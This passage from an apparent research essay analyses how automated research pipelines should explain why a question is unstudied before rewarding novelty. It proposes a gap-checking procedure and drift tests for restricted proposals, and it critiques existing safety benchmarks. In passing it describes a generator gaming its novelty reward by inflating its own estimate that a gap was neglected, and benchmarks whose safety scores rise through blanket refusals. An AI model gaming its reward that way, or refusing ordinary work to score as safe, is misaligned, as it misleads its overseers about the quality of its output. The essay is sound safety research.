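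The figure of 64% assumes that teams make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if their pipelines use similar models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so newer models may be no more independent than the now old ones Spiro tested. Neither study asked models to judge risky research.

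When teams share errors, mistakes happen less often but involve more teams at once. Suppose the 20 teams rely on three models, and all teams with the same model make the same mistakes. The chance that anyone goes ahead falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, but about seven teams would then go ahead together. The average number of teams that go ahead is one whether errors are shared or independent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Teams can pool their information and reasoning, though sharing a hazardous idea may itself do harm. Each team can also require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where the value of an action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Finally, teams can defer to a group decision, such as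 a law or a majority vote. A vote among language models would be a poor substitute if their errors are as similar as Spiro found, because three votes would provide little more information than one.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If five reviewers can each veto an idea, and each wrongly vetoes 5% of good ones, the pipeline loses 23% of its good ideas. A shared list of forbidden topics would have the same flaw if any organisation could add to it.

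### What silence says about other people's judgement

A team could try to correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* models researchers deciding whether to write a paper that might be harmful. One researcher's choice matters only if nobody else writes the paper. A rational researcher therefore assumes that the others have decided not to write it, takes that as a sign that they thought it harmful, and doesn't write it either.

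This would be a strong argument for caution about every literature gap if other people had considered every question. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an idea is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each team judges correctly 70% of the time. One team thinks the idea is good. If it knows that two other teams looked at the idea and declined, the chance that the idea is good falls from 70% to 30%:

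odds = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 0.43, or a probability of 30%

But if there is only a 10% chance that the other teams ever looked, their silence only lowers the probability from 70% to 69%. Most literature gaps are probably like this. The argument is strong when many capable people work close to the question and would have noticed it, but very weak for an odd combination of concepts that only a program would propose.

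### The case against caution

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the curse causes less trouble in practice than the formula suggests, because institutions already catch many mistakes. A researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because drug development has many later stages that can detect dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where such protections are weak or missing. One example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended by citing internal reviews designed for ordinary projects.

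Hornbein (2020) raises a stronger objection in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*. People already face plenty of pressure not to act alone, including conformity, loyalty and punishment, so a general rule of deference would mainly slow progress. Hornbein wants advocates of inaction to argue from specific harms. For a pipeline, that would mean blocking an idea only when someone can say what might go wrong.

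Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They say history does not clearly show that deference would have done more good than harm, since many advances came from people whom existing institutions tried to suppress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that the curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. This is less reassuring for automated research, because a program does not face the career risks and disapproving colleagues that lead people to defer. The people who run it do, but they may never look at most of its ideas.

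Restrictions can also serve the people who impose them rather than the public. In the late nineteenth century, ranchers in the American Southwest put up barbed-wire fences that often blocked roads. Anyone who asked why would have easily learned the reason, but it would not have justified the fences. Research restrictions can have political motives too, as critics of the limits on federally funded gun-violence research have argued.

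### A secret gap worth crossing

Public-key cryptography is a good example of the benefits. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an insider's account from the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, that managing those keys was difficult for the armed forces in the 1960s. Nobody looked for an alternative because one seemed obviously impossible.

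Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. It described a call in which the recipient adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, although the two speakers share no secret. In 1970, Ellis proved that coded messages could also be secure without a shared secret. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

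Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea openly in 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis describes one of their methods as practically identical to one of Williamson's. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which Ellis regards as a variant of the method Cocks had found. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021) acknowledges that the security of global communications now depends on public-key cryptography.

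A perfect novelty check in early 1976 would have rated public-key cryptography as new, and an inquiry would probably have found no reason to hold back. The British reports on it were classified, no series of public papers had stopped abruptly, and the specialists who knew about the work could not disclose it. A rule of stopping at every unexplained gap would have blocked Diffie and Hellman, because they had no way to find the explanation.

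The open researchers also went beyond the secret work. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. Soldiers receive keys through a chain of command and seldom need to communicate securely with strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens constantly do. The British cryptographers also did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. People who restrict a discovery may therefore not know how useful it would be to others.

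The benefits came with drawbacks. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, Hannigan (2016) admits that the agency had not been keen to share its work with academics and praises what open encryption made possible. But he also describes terrorists and criminals using encrypted services to hide.

One success cannot show how often filling a gap left by secrecy does good. Around the same period, the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps only four governments then knew. Its staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether the staff were right.

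### How costly a mistake has to be

The choice between proceeding and stopping depends on how likely a gap is to be deliberate and how much harm crossing it would do. Let p be the chance that the gap is deliberate, B the average benefit of pursuing an idea that isn't in a deliberate gap, and C the average net cost of pursuing one that is. Stopping brings neither benefit nor cost, so it beats proceeding only if

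p × C > (1 − p) × B, or C ÷ B > (1 − p) ÷ p

In the example, p is 0.54%. Stopping all 3,720 accepted ideas would prevent 20 crossings and give up 3,700 other ideas, so it is worthwhile only if the average crossing does more than 3,700 ÷ 20 = 185 times as much harm as an ordinary idea does good. If an ordinary idea is worth $10,000 on average, the average crossing would have to do over $1.85 million in harm. Many crossings that involve trade secrets or academic taboos would do less harm than that, while one that created a serious risk of a pandemic would do far more.

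Inquiring first changes the calculation. Suppose an inquiry uses up the equivalent of 5% of an ordinary idea's benefit, detects half the deliberate gaps, and wrongly stops 1% of the other ideas. The table shows which default is best, with the harm from a crossing given as a multiple of the ordinary benefit.

| Ideas | Chance that the gap is deliberate | Proceed if a crossing costs | Inquire first if it costs | Stop if it costs |
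|---|---|---|---|---|
| A field with few restrictions | 0.01% | under 1,200 | 1,200 to 18,800 | over 18,800 |
| All accepted ideas in the example | 0.54% | under 22 | 22 to 348 | over 348 |
| The 80 ideas with both warning signs | 13.5% | under 0.9 | 0.9 to 12 | over 12 |

For the 80 suspicious ideas, inquiring is worthwhile even if crossing a deliberate gap does only about as much harm as an ordinary idea does good. For all the accepted ideas together, being able to inquire nearly doubles the level of harm at which stopping becomes worthwhile, from 185 to 348.

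These results depend heavily on how often inquiries succeed. If inquiries revealed only 5% of deliberate gaps, as might happen with classified work, inquiring would never be the best choice for the accepted ideas as a whole. The choice would again be between proceeding and stopping, with the threshold at 185.

Unjustified restrictions lower the average harm from exploring a deliberate gap. Suppose that 15 of the 20 deliberate gaps would each do 300 times as much harm, if explored, as an ordinary idea does good, but the other five would each do 200 times as much good as an ordinary idea. The average net harm is then (15 × 300 − 5 × 200) ÷ 20 = 175, just below the break-even point of 185, so proceeding would be slightly better than stopping. Without those five, the average would be 300, and stopping would be better.

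A single disaster can raise the average harm enough to change the default. If 19 crossings do no harm and one does harm equal to 10,000 times the ordinary benefit, the average harm is 500 times that benefit, and under the table's rule the pipeline would stop all 3,720 ideas. It would be much less wasteful to work out which field could produce such a disaster and set a stricter default there.

### Matching the default to the action

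The harm from a crossing also depends on whether anyone can undo it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) argues that automated agents should rely more on checks before acting when their actions are harder to reverse. For example, preventing a failed laboratory run is far more useful than trying to reverse one. The argument concerns wasted experiments and destructive software changes, but it applies at least as well to restricted research.

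The table below gives a reasonable default for each combination, where severity means the worst plausible harm if the gap turns out to be deliberate.

| Next action | Limited harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as drafting a proposal in a private log | Proceed | Inquire first |
| Hard to undo, such as publishing a method or releasing an organism | Inquire first | Stop until someone finds an explanation |

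The same idea can move down the table as it develops. A pipeline might draft a proposal about an unexplained gap in materials science without any inquiry, then inquire before it publishes the results. A proposal is easy to reverse only while few people have seen it, because deleting a file doesn't undo a disclosure. In a field where a proposal alone could help someone cause serious harm, even drafting belongs in the bottom row.

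Later checks can justify a more relaxed default early on, as with Armstrong's malaria drug, but only if they test for the relevant danger. A pipeline has such a check if it hands proposals to a laboratory with a competent safety board, but not if it runs a simulation and posts the paper automatically. Adding a review of the paper's statistics would not provide that check.

If an auditor inquires and finds nothing, the gap is less likely to be deliberate. With the 50% success rate assumed above, that chance roughly halves, so the potential harm would have to be roughly twice as large to justify stopping. For most ideas, this is enough to go ahead. It may not be enough where the worst outcome is a pandemic, or where the most likely restriction is classification, which an inquiry would seldom uncover.

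Stopping can also become permanent by accident if nobody returns to the idea. American microbiologists avoided this in mid-1974 by agreeing to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, only until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines under which the work could resume.

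## Making a pipeline explain a gap before rewarding novelty

A pipeline needs a default only for gaps that remain unexplained, but if it never looks for explanations, it has to apply that default to every gap. Looking for them can be practical, because the reason for a gap lies in the past and evidence of it may already exist. By contrast, Ding and colleagues point out that nobody can check whether a hypothesis is correct when a program proposes it, so developers rely on a judge's opinion of its novelty and plausibility.

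### What current systems ask

In October 2026, Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, described a coding agent that chooses its own research question by following written instructions. The agent lists recent technologies, looks for problems in other fields that they might help with, and writes about 15 candidate questions. It then puts each one through six checks:

- whether the study really needs the new technology
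- whether anyone has already applied the technology to that problem
- whether the answer simply follows from definitions or from how the data arose
- whether public data can confirm any judgements the AI makes
- whether the agent can get access to the technology
- whose decision each possible answer would change

None of these checks covers why the question is still open. The closest step comes earlier, when the agent looks for judgements that people could not make until a new technology removed some constraint. That search is based on one explanation, that people lacked the means until recently, and the agent never compares it with others.

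The agent scores candidates on seven axes but selects by the total of five: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The other two are feasibility and strength of verification. A safety check comes only after selection. It might catch a dangerous experiment, but it is unlikely to catch a trade secret or a topic that scientists quietly avoid.

In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) come closer to asking why a gap exists. Their program builds a graph of claims from machine learning papers and searches it for patterns, such as several methods failing under the same condition. The graph can record which evidence supports a gap and which weakens it. Language-model agents then review each candidate gap. One looks for support, another looks for counterevidence, a third judges feasibility, and a fourth checks whether the gap has a plausible explanation. A critic then gives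 a final assessment. A gap passes if its overall score is at least 0.60 and the critic accepts it with a confidence of at least 0.50. Across five topics, 836 patterns led to 39 verified gaps.

In SGHA, however, support means evidence that a question is unresolved. A public call to leave a question alone would be evidence that it is unresolved, so it might strengthen support for the gap. An earlier screen labels each gap as trivial, known and open, known and solved, or novel, but has no label for gaps left on purpose. The agent that looks for an explanation only has to find a plausible one and doesn't have to compare it with other explanations.

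*Tree-of-Ideas* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI papers build on one another and which gaps persist. It has a field for why a gap is still open, but the prompt defines the reason in advance as the shared assumption that blocks progress. Under another prompt, a gap that recurs in independent lines of research counts as strong evidence of a real open problem. A moratorium would leave the same gap in every line of research, so that deliberate gap would count as strong evidence too.

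Tree-of-Ideas also rejects any idea that an expert could summarise as one known method plus another. In biology, this test might reject a mirror cell as mirror-image chemistry plus synthetic cells. That rejection would not be based on the danger, and the test would also reject neglected combinations.

*MotivGraph-SoIQ* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model as a mentor that questions each idea and can reject it. The mentor's prompts include the question of why nobody is using the method now, which is almost a request to explain the gap. But the question is meant to test the idea's merit, and the mentor does no searching of its own. A scoring rubric from Sinhahajari and colleagues gives full marks to a question that targets a substantive, central gap, whatever caused the gap.

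### A procedure in six steps

No published system appears to carry out the whole procedure below, though several have parts of it.

1. **Restate the gap** as one narrow question, along with the result that would answer it and other names for its concepts. A broad area can have several gaps with different causes, as cold fusion does.
2. **Search for earlier attempts**, including failed ones, under all of those names. If somebody has already answered the question, its novelty is zero and the procedure ends.
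3. **List the rival explanations.** These are neglect, intractability, low value, a deliberate choice, and published work that the search missed. "Unknown" is also on the list.
4. **Gather evidence for and against each one**, from the publication record and from outside sources such as moratorium statements. Save the passage behind every claim and a log of every search that found nothing.
5. **Assign probabilities** that add up to 100%, starting from the base rates for the field.
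6. **Grant, withhold or refer** the novelty reward.

Neglect needs its own standard of evidence because it leaves no document to cite. A checker can infer it when a thorough search turns up no other reason for the gap and would probably have found one if it existed, especially if something explains why people overlooked the question, such as a tool that appeared only last year. In a field with a lot of classified work, the same search would be less likely to find the reason, so the checker should leave more probability on "unknown".

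The reward then depends on two rules:

novelty reward = novelty score × probability that the gap is neglected

refer the idea to a person if the probability that the gap is deliberate ≥ the referral threshold

In the earlier example, about 54% of the ideas that passed scoring were neglected gaps. An idea the checker found no evidence about would therefore keep about half its novelty score. All such ideas lose the same proportion, so the ranking changes only when the checker finds evidence about a particular idea.

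One objection is that the first rule discourages work on hard problems, which a more capable system might solve. But once the means to answer a question exist, any gap that remains is a neglected one. Fujimura's search for constraints that technology has removed could supply evidence of what has changed.

The second rule is necessary because the first barely reacts to a small risk. An idea that is 85% likely to be neglected and 10% likely to be deliberate keeps 85% of its novelty score, although a 10% chance of entering a restricted area may be far too high. The threshold can come from the cost of a review:

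referral threshold = cost of a review ÷ (harm from crossing a deliberate gap × chance that the review prevents it)

If a review costs $100, a crossing does $10,000 of harm and review prevents half of crossings, the threshold is 2%. If the harm is $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.02%, which is below the 0.54% average in the example, so a person would have to review nearly every idea in such a field. The formula leaves out good ideas that reviewers stop by mistake, and including them would raise the threshold somewhat.

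The pipeline should withhold the novelty reward when "unknown" has more than half of the probability, until somebody adds evidence.

### One idea worked through

In one of Fujimura's runs, the agent's second-highest-scoring question was whether general-purpose programs that separate mixed sounds preserve faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it could not access the model it needed. The search results and numbers below are invented.

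The checker restates the question as whether listeners can still identify the faintest species after such a program has processed a field recording. It searches for "source separation", "denoising" and similar terms, and finds several tools designed for birdsong but no test of a general-purpose one.

| Explanation | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected | The general-purpose programs are new, and bird researchers mostly use their own tools | 70% |
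| Missed by the search | The checker could not search some ecology journals | 10% |
| Intractable | No published failures, and other groups have access to the model | 8% |
| Low value | Bird surveys often have to discard noisy recordings, so an answer would be useful | 4% |
| Deliberate | No restriction found | 0.5% |
| Unknown | | 7.5% |

This pipeline could not do the study because the agent lacked access, but that doesn't explain why nobody else has done it, so it is only weak evidence that the gap is intractable.

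An idea with a novelty score of 0.9 and a 70% chance of having been neglected gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. Its 0.5% chance of being a deliberate gap is below the 2% threshold, so the pipeline grants the reward without a referral. Another idea with a novelty score of 0.95 but only a 40% chance of having been neglected would get 0.38.

If the checker also finds a notice that the owners of the best recordings withhold them to hide where rare birds nest, the probability of a deliberate gap rises to 6% and that of neglect falls to 64.5%. The reward falls only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.58, but the idea now goes to a human reviewer, who could quickly approve a version that uses recordings of common birds.

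### What false flags cost

Suppose the procedure checks the 3,720 ideas that passed scoring in the earlier example, 20 of which were deliberate gaps. If it flags 80% of the deliberate gaps and 5% of the rest, it flags 16 deliberate gaps and about 185 legitimate ideas, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. Among the ideas it doesn't flag, the share of deliberate gaps falls from 0.54% to 0.11%.

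At an hour per idea, one person would need about five weeks to review all 201 flagged ideas. Blocking them automatically would save that time, but it would lose 185 legitimate ideas to prevent 16 crossings. Automatic blocking is worthwhile only if the average crossing does more than about 12 times as much harm as the average legitimate idea does good.

The 80% estimate is optimistic, especially for classified work. The two warning signs from the publication record flagged only 80 ideas, which included about 11 of the 20 deliberate gaps. The procedure would find five more but would require about 120 extra reviews.

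Lowering the rate of false flags would help a great deal. Liu and colleagues, who built ClaimNov, audited seven novelty checks and found that the ones that rejected more unoriginal work also tended to reject more ideas that researchers later pursued. But when they gave a language-model judge a list of matching earlier work for each claim in a proposal, its false-alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 1.5%. The table applies those rates to the example, assuming that the procedure still catches 16 deliberate gaps.

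| Rate of false flags | Legitimate ideas flagged | Share of flags that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 437 | 3.5% | 453 |
| 5% | 185 | 8% | 201 |
| 1.5% | 56 | 22% | 72 |

The audit tested whether ideas were new, which is probably easier to determine than why a gap exists, so the lowest rate is a target rather than an expected result.

### Invented explanations

A language model asked why a question is open will nearly always give an answer, and a wrong answer may sound as convincing as a right one. A program can at least check that the evidence exists. SGHA keeps an extracted claim only if its supporting passage matches the text of the paper. A gap checker could apply the same rule to any claim that researchers halted the work or that an experiment failed, and move the probability to "unknown" if no passage matches.

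Matching cannot show that the passage explains the gap, because a paper may report a real failure that had nothing to do with why other researchers avoided the topic. The ClaimNov results suggest that cited evidence makes a judge of novelty more accurate, but nobody appears to have tested whether it also makes explanations of gaps more accurate.

### Rewards that favour one answer

Training can unintentionally stop a model from answering that researchers left a gap on purpose. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to train a "gap finder" for machine learning research. For each gap, the model must name a methodological deficiency in earlier work, such as a missing mechanism. It loses the 85% of its reward that comes from the scoring rubric unless a judge gives it full credit for methodological focus. An answer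 such as "researchers agreed to stop" would presumably fail that test.

The reference answers come from published papers that went on to propose a solution, so probably none of the training examples has a restriction as the right answer. This design makes sense for finding new machine learning methods, but in biology it could train a model never to report a deliberate gap.

Rewarding neglect creates a similar incentive. A generator that set its own probabilities could double its novelty reward by raising its estimate of the chance of neglect from 50% to 100%, without changing the idea. A separate checker should set the probabilities, and developers should reward it for accuracy on gaps whose causes they already know. They would have to include far more deliberate gaps than occur naturally, because otherwise a checker that never answered "deliberate" would be right not to for 99.5% of the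 accepted ideas in the example. They would then have to correct for the true base rate.

The gap checker should also be able to search for evidence itself and withhold the novelty reward. In Fujimura's system, a different model criticises the top five candidates without seeing their scores. Over five runs it raised 119 points, and the agent at least partly adopted 89 of them. The criticism improved the studies' comparisons and measurements but never changed which question the agent chose. The mentor in Lei and colleagues' system can reject an idea outright, but it depends on evidence that the idea's author provides. A checker that can both search and withhold the reward is untested for this purpose, and it might share the generator's mistakes if it is built on a similar model.

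### Reasons missing from the record

Even an honest checker will often find no explanation for a gap. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) observes that much of what scientists know about dead ends is unwritten or unpublished. That knowledge remains in failed experiments, rejected grants, abandoned notebooks and laboratories' informal lists of ideas they have ruled out.

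"Unknown" therefore has to be an acceptable answer. SGHA similarly reports a "low-signal" result when the evidence is too weak to support a research problem. When Gharat and Komiyama gave it only 50 papers on one topic, it verified one gap but proposed no final problem. Their result concerns whether a problem is well supported, so it doesn't show how well "unknown" would work as an answer to why a gap exists.

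Under the formula, an "unknown" gap receives no novelty reward, but the idea keeps its scores for feasibility and impact, and the default for unexplained gaps determines what happens next. If "unknown" received the same novelty reward as neglect, the checker could skip the search. Discarding every unexplained idea, on the other hand, would create pressure to invent reasons. A missing or unreadable answer should also count as "unknown". SGHA's first screen instead keeps a gap when the model fails to label it, and relies on later steps to catch mistakes.

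This design favours gaps whose neglect is easy to document, such as questions that papers list as future work, over questions that nobody has mentioned. Some of the most original ideas may therefore lose part of their reward.

### Delay

The automated steps should add fairly little time. In Fujimura's runs, the agent took 33 to 72 minutes to choose a question and 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work to reach a first draft. Each critique of five candidates cost about $2. At that price, checking all 3,720 ideas would cost about $1,500, although explaining a gap would probably take more searching than a critique.

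The benefits may justify some of that effort. When Li and colleagues removed the notes on unresolved gaps from Tree-of-Ideas, the average rating from language-model judges fell from 6.27 to 5.55 out of 10. Those notes record which gaps persist, so the result only indirectly supports investigating why they persist.

Human review is the slow step. In the example, the last idea in the review queue would wait about five weeks, while the 3,519 unflagged ideas could go ahead at once. Developers could give the checker a time limit, after which it must answer "unknown", and let easily reversible work continue during a review. Neither measure has been tested in this setting. Reviewers could also start with the ideas that have the highest expected harm, so that those with the least at stake wait longest.

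## Testing idea generators for proposals in restricted areas

Whether an explanation step is worth its delay depends on how often a pipeline would propose restricted work without one. Developers have mostly tested how pipelines respond to dangerous requests rather than that rate.

A refusal test counts how often a system declines openly dangerous requests, while a drift test counts how often its proposals land in a restricted area when it is given an ordinary goal. A system could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might refuse to plan a mirror bacterium but suggest one when asked for new uses of mirror-image molecules. Only a drift test is relevant to the claim about novelty scores, because in a refusal test the user has already chosen the topic.

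### What existing tests measured

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested whether Google's Co-Scientist would reject dangerous research goals and still accept safe ones. They used language models to compile 1,200 adversarial goals on 40 topics and slightly more than 2,000 safe goals. Co-Scientist passed every check, though they call the analysis preliminary. They have not published the data because the adversarial goals are sensitive, but they may share it on request.

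Including safe goals strengthens this test, since a system that refused everything would have failed it. But the test covered only the decision to accept or reject a goal. Gottweis and colleagues are also concerned that safe goals could lead to unsafe hypotheses, and the test didn't cover the preliminary safety assessment that one of Co-Scientist's agents makes of each hypothesis. The agent makes this assessment without searching the web, so it could miss a moratorium that the model had not learned about in training. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) mentions further internal and external evaluations, including independent ones on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but gives no results.

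*SafeScientist* (2025) introduced a pipeline with several safety checks and a benchmark called SciSafetyBench, which has 240 risky research tasks in six fields. These are divided equally among four sources of risk: openly malicious requests, harmful aims behind an innocent description, harmless aims with accidental consequences, and work that is hazardous to carry out. Another 120 tasks involve laboratory tools. The main comparison with other pipelines used 20 of the biology tasks.

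| System | Tasks refused | Average safety score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without its request filter | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with the filter | 90% | 4.83 |

A refusal automatically scored 5. With the filter, SafeScientist refused 18 of the 20 tasks and averaged 4.83, so the other two tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the filter. The rise therefore seems to come entirely from refusals. A program that refused everything would have scored 5, and the benchmark has no ordinary goals to check whether a program refuses those too.

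Another *SafeScientist* experiment comes closer to a drift test because it scored the ideas themselves, although its tasks were risky from the start. Adding a safety agent to the step that finalises each idea raised the average score from between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the field, to about 4 in every field. These numbers need some caution because the caption of the results table still labels its values as placeholders.

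*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeScientist so that warnings from one stage stay visible at later stages, and so that the program judges each tool call in light of earlier ones. On SciSafetyBench, with four language models, SciTrace refused 92% to 95% of the tasks, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 90% for SafeScientist. Its tool calls were safe 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 76% to 81%. Keeping a record of warnings might help against drift, where a proposal approaches a restricted area in small steps. But these tasks were all high-risk too, so the test didn't measure how often an ordinary goal leads to a restricted proposal.

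In the same comparison, a version of Co-Scientist refused only 12% to 20% of the tasks. Google has not released Co-Scientist's full code, so this was presumably a reconstruction without Google's own classifiers. An auditor therefore can't assume that a good result for one version of a system applies to another. Testing the underlying model isn't enough either. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that putting a language model inside a chemistry research agent can weaken its refusals, although some combinations of model and agent left them unchanged or strengthened them.

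Most research on idea generation has understandably stayed away from dangerous subjects. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) covers mainstream machine learning and avoids inherently hazardous fields. Artiles and colleagues varied how far their generator moved from familiar research, but only within low-risk literature. The safety benchmarks cover dangerous subjects but don't vary the weight on novelty, and no experiment appears to have done both.

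### A design for the missing experiment

Researchers could start with a list of restricted areas and pair each with an unrestricted topic in the same field. Both should have few or no papers of their own, and the literature around them should be similar in size and age. Otherwise, a difference in the number of proposals might only mean that generators produce more proposals in young or busy fields.

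However, the pairs should not be matched on feasibility or impact. The argument for a bias is that people tend to restrict work that would succeed and matter, so matching on those qualities would remove the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

The generator should start from ordinary papers. Tang and Yang build each starting set from one anchor paper and four related papers chosen through citations, which can serve as a template. Since generated ideas tend to stay near their starting papers, each set should be about equally close to both topics in a pair. A specialist should check that none of the papers proposes the restricted work or mentions the restriction.

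Only the weight on novelty should change between settings. If every criterion uses the same scale, the total score could be

score = (1 − w) × (feasibility + impact) ÷ 2 + w × novelty

When w is 0, novelty doesn't count. At 1/3 all three criteria count equally, and at 1 only novelty counts. The novelty scores must vary enough for the weight to matter. AutoResearchClaw's check scores ordinary papers close to the maximum, so raising w would hardly change the ranking until novelty was almost the only criterion.

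The simplest version of the test generates one pool of proposals and re-ranks it at each weight. Every setting then has the same candidates, so any difference must come from the scoring, and specialists need to label each proposal only once.

A separate run should also give the generator the weight, because a request for novelty may change what it proposes. In Tang and Yang's results, ideas from a single prompt for a novel idea "grounded in the literature" had an average distance of 0.265 from the starting papers. Ideas from Agent Laboratory, whose prompts ask for ideas "unlike anything seen before", averaged 0.382. The wording may explain the difference, but Agent Laboratory also uses several agents and searches for more papers.

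Artiles and colleagues' generator already has a suitable setting:

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

A higher β favours combinations that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. Artiles and colleagues standardised both measures so that neither dominates, and set β to 0.7 after trying several values. They also had one language model write up the combinations from every method, so that differences in writing would not affect the ratings. A drift test should likewise use one model for the write-ups at every setting.

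Specialists would then assign each proposal to a topic from a list that includes the restricted topics, their matched partners and "other". They may well recognise a restricted topic, but they should not know the proposal's score or the weight that produced it. Gottweis and colleagues similarly hid from their expert raters which system had written each hypothesis. Two specialists should label each proposal independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

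Suppose a pool of 10,000 proposals contains 40 on restricted topics and 40 on matched unrestricted topics, and the pipeline keeps the top 1,000.

| Weight on novelty | Restricted proposals kept | Matched proposals kept | Enrichment, restricted | Enrichment, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Here, raising the novelty weight from 0 to 1/3 increases both kinds of proposal by half, so scoring for novelty steers the pipeline towards thinly studied topics in general. The feasibility and impact scores favour the restricted topics, which is why the two kinds tie when only novelty counts. Someone who tested only restricted topics would have seen the rise from 8 to 12 and might have attributed all of it to novelty.

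The researchers should also compare the average score on each criterion to see whether proposals in restricted areas score higher for feasibility and impact.

### How many proposals are enough

The numbers in the example are too small for firm conclusions, since chance could easily explain a difference between 12 of 40 and 6 of 40. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large would require about 120 proposals of each kind, or a pool of about 30,000 at the same rates.

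Finding no restricted proposals at all can be even more misleading. If the true rate is p and the proposals are independent, then

chance of finding none in n proposals = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of a generator's proposals fall in restricted areas, a test of 300 proposals has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of finding none. Finding none in 300 is therefore compatible with a true rate near 1%. When a test finds none, a common shortcut for the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is to divide 3 by the number of proposals tested.

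By the same rule, if Co-Scientist made no mistakes on its 1,200 adversarial goals, its error rate on similar goals is probably below 0.25%. The rule gives no limit for goals of a different kind.

The next table shows how quickly the required numbers grow. The last column is for two separately generated batches and assumes an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| True rate of restricted proposals | Proposals needed to rule it out, if none turn up | Proposals needed per setting to detect a doubling |
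|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 435 |
| 1% | 300 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 235,000 |

The working range for the base rate is 0.01% to 1%, so an ordinary sample could require a great deal of labelling. At two minutes per proposal, one specialist would need about 1,600 hours to label two batches of 23,500. Choosing starting papers close to restricted areas would reduce the labelling. If that raised the rate to 5%, two batches of 435 would be enough, and labelling them would take about 29 hours. The 5% would not represent everyday use, so the researchers would need a separate random sample to estimate the usual rate.

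Proposals from the same starting papers also tend to resemble one another. Suppose the 300 proposals come from 30 starting sets, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each set. They then provide about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 158 independent proposals. If none of them falls in a restricted area, the highest plausible rate of such proposals is 1.9% rather than 1%. Using more starting sets is therefore better than generating more proposals from each.

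Researchers may be able to score and rank existing ideas at different weights instead of generating new ones. Tang and Yang's 219,655 ideas would include about 22 restricted ones if the rate were 1 in 10,000, or about 220 if it were 1 in 1,000. A language model could first filter out the clearly unrelated ideas, as long as specialists checked a random sample of those it discarded.

### Running the test safely

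The experiment only requires identifying each proposal's topic, so the generator should write just a title and a one-sentence question, and the pipeline should stop before it plans any methods. Specialists should choose a topic label and write nothing about how to do the work. This makes the feasibility score cruder because the judge has so little information, but more detail would create the material that a restriction is meant to prevent.

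Even a list of titles could be an attention hazard once someone has picked out the restricted ones. The researchers should encrypt the proposals, give access only to the people labelling them, and publish only counts and average scores for broad areas. They should delete the text when they no longer need it. Outsiders could not then check the labels, just as they cannot check Co-Scientist's unpublished goals. An independent auditor could relabel a sample under the same access rules before the deletion.

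Annotators need some protection too. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 2,400 harmful and 600 safe scientific questions in 12 disciplines, used only annotators who had a relevant doctorate or were studying for one. They learned beforehand what kind of content to expect, gave their consent, and could skip any item without penalty. A drift test should record how many proposals annotators skip at each setting, because if they tend to skip the most worrying ones, the count of restricted proposals will be too low.

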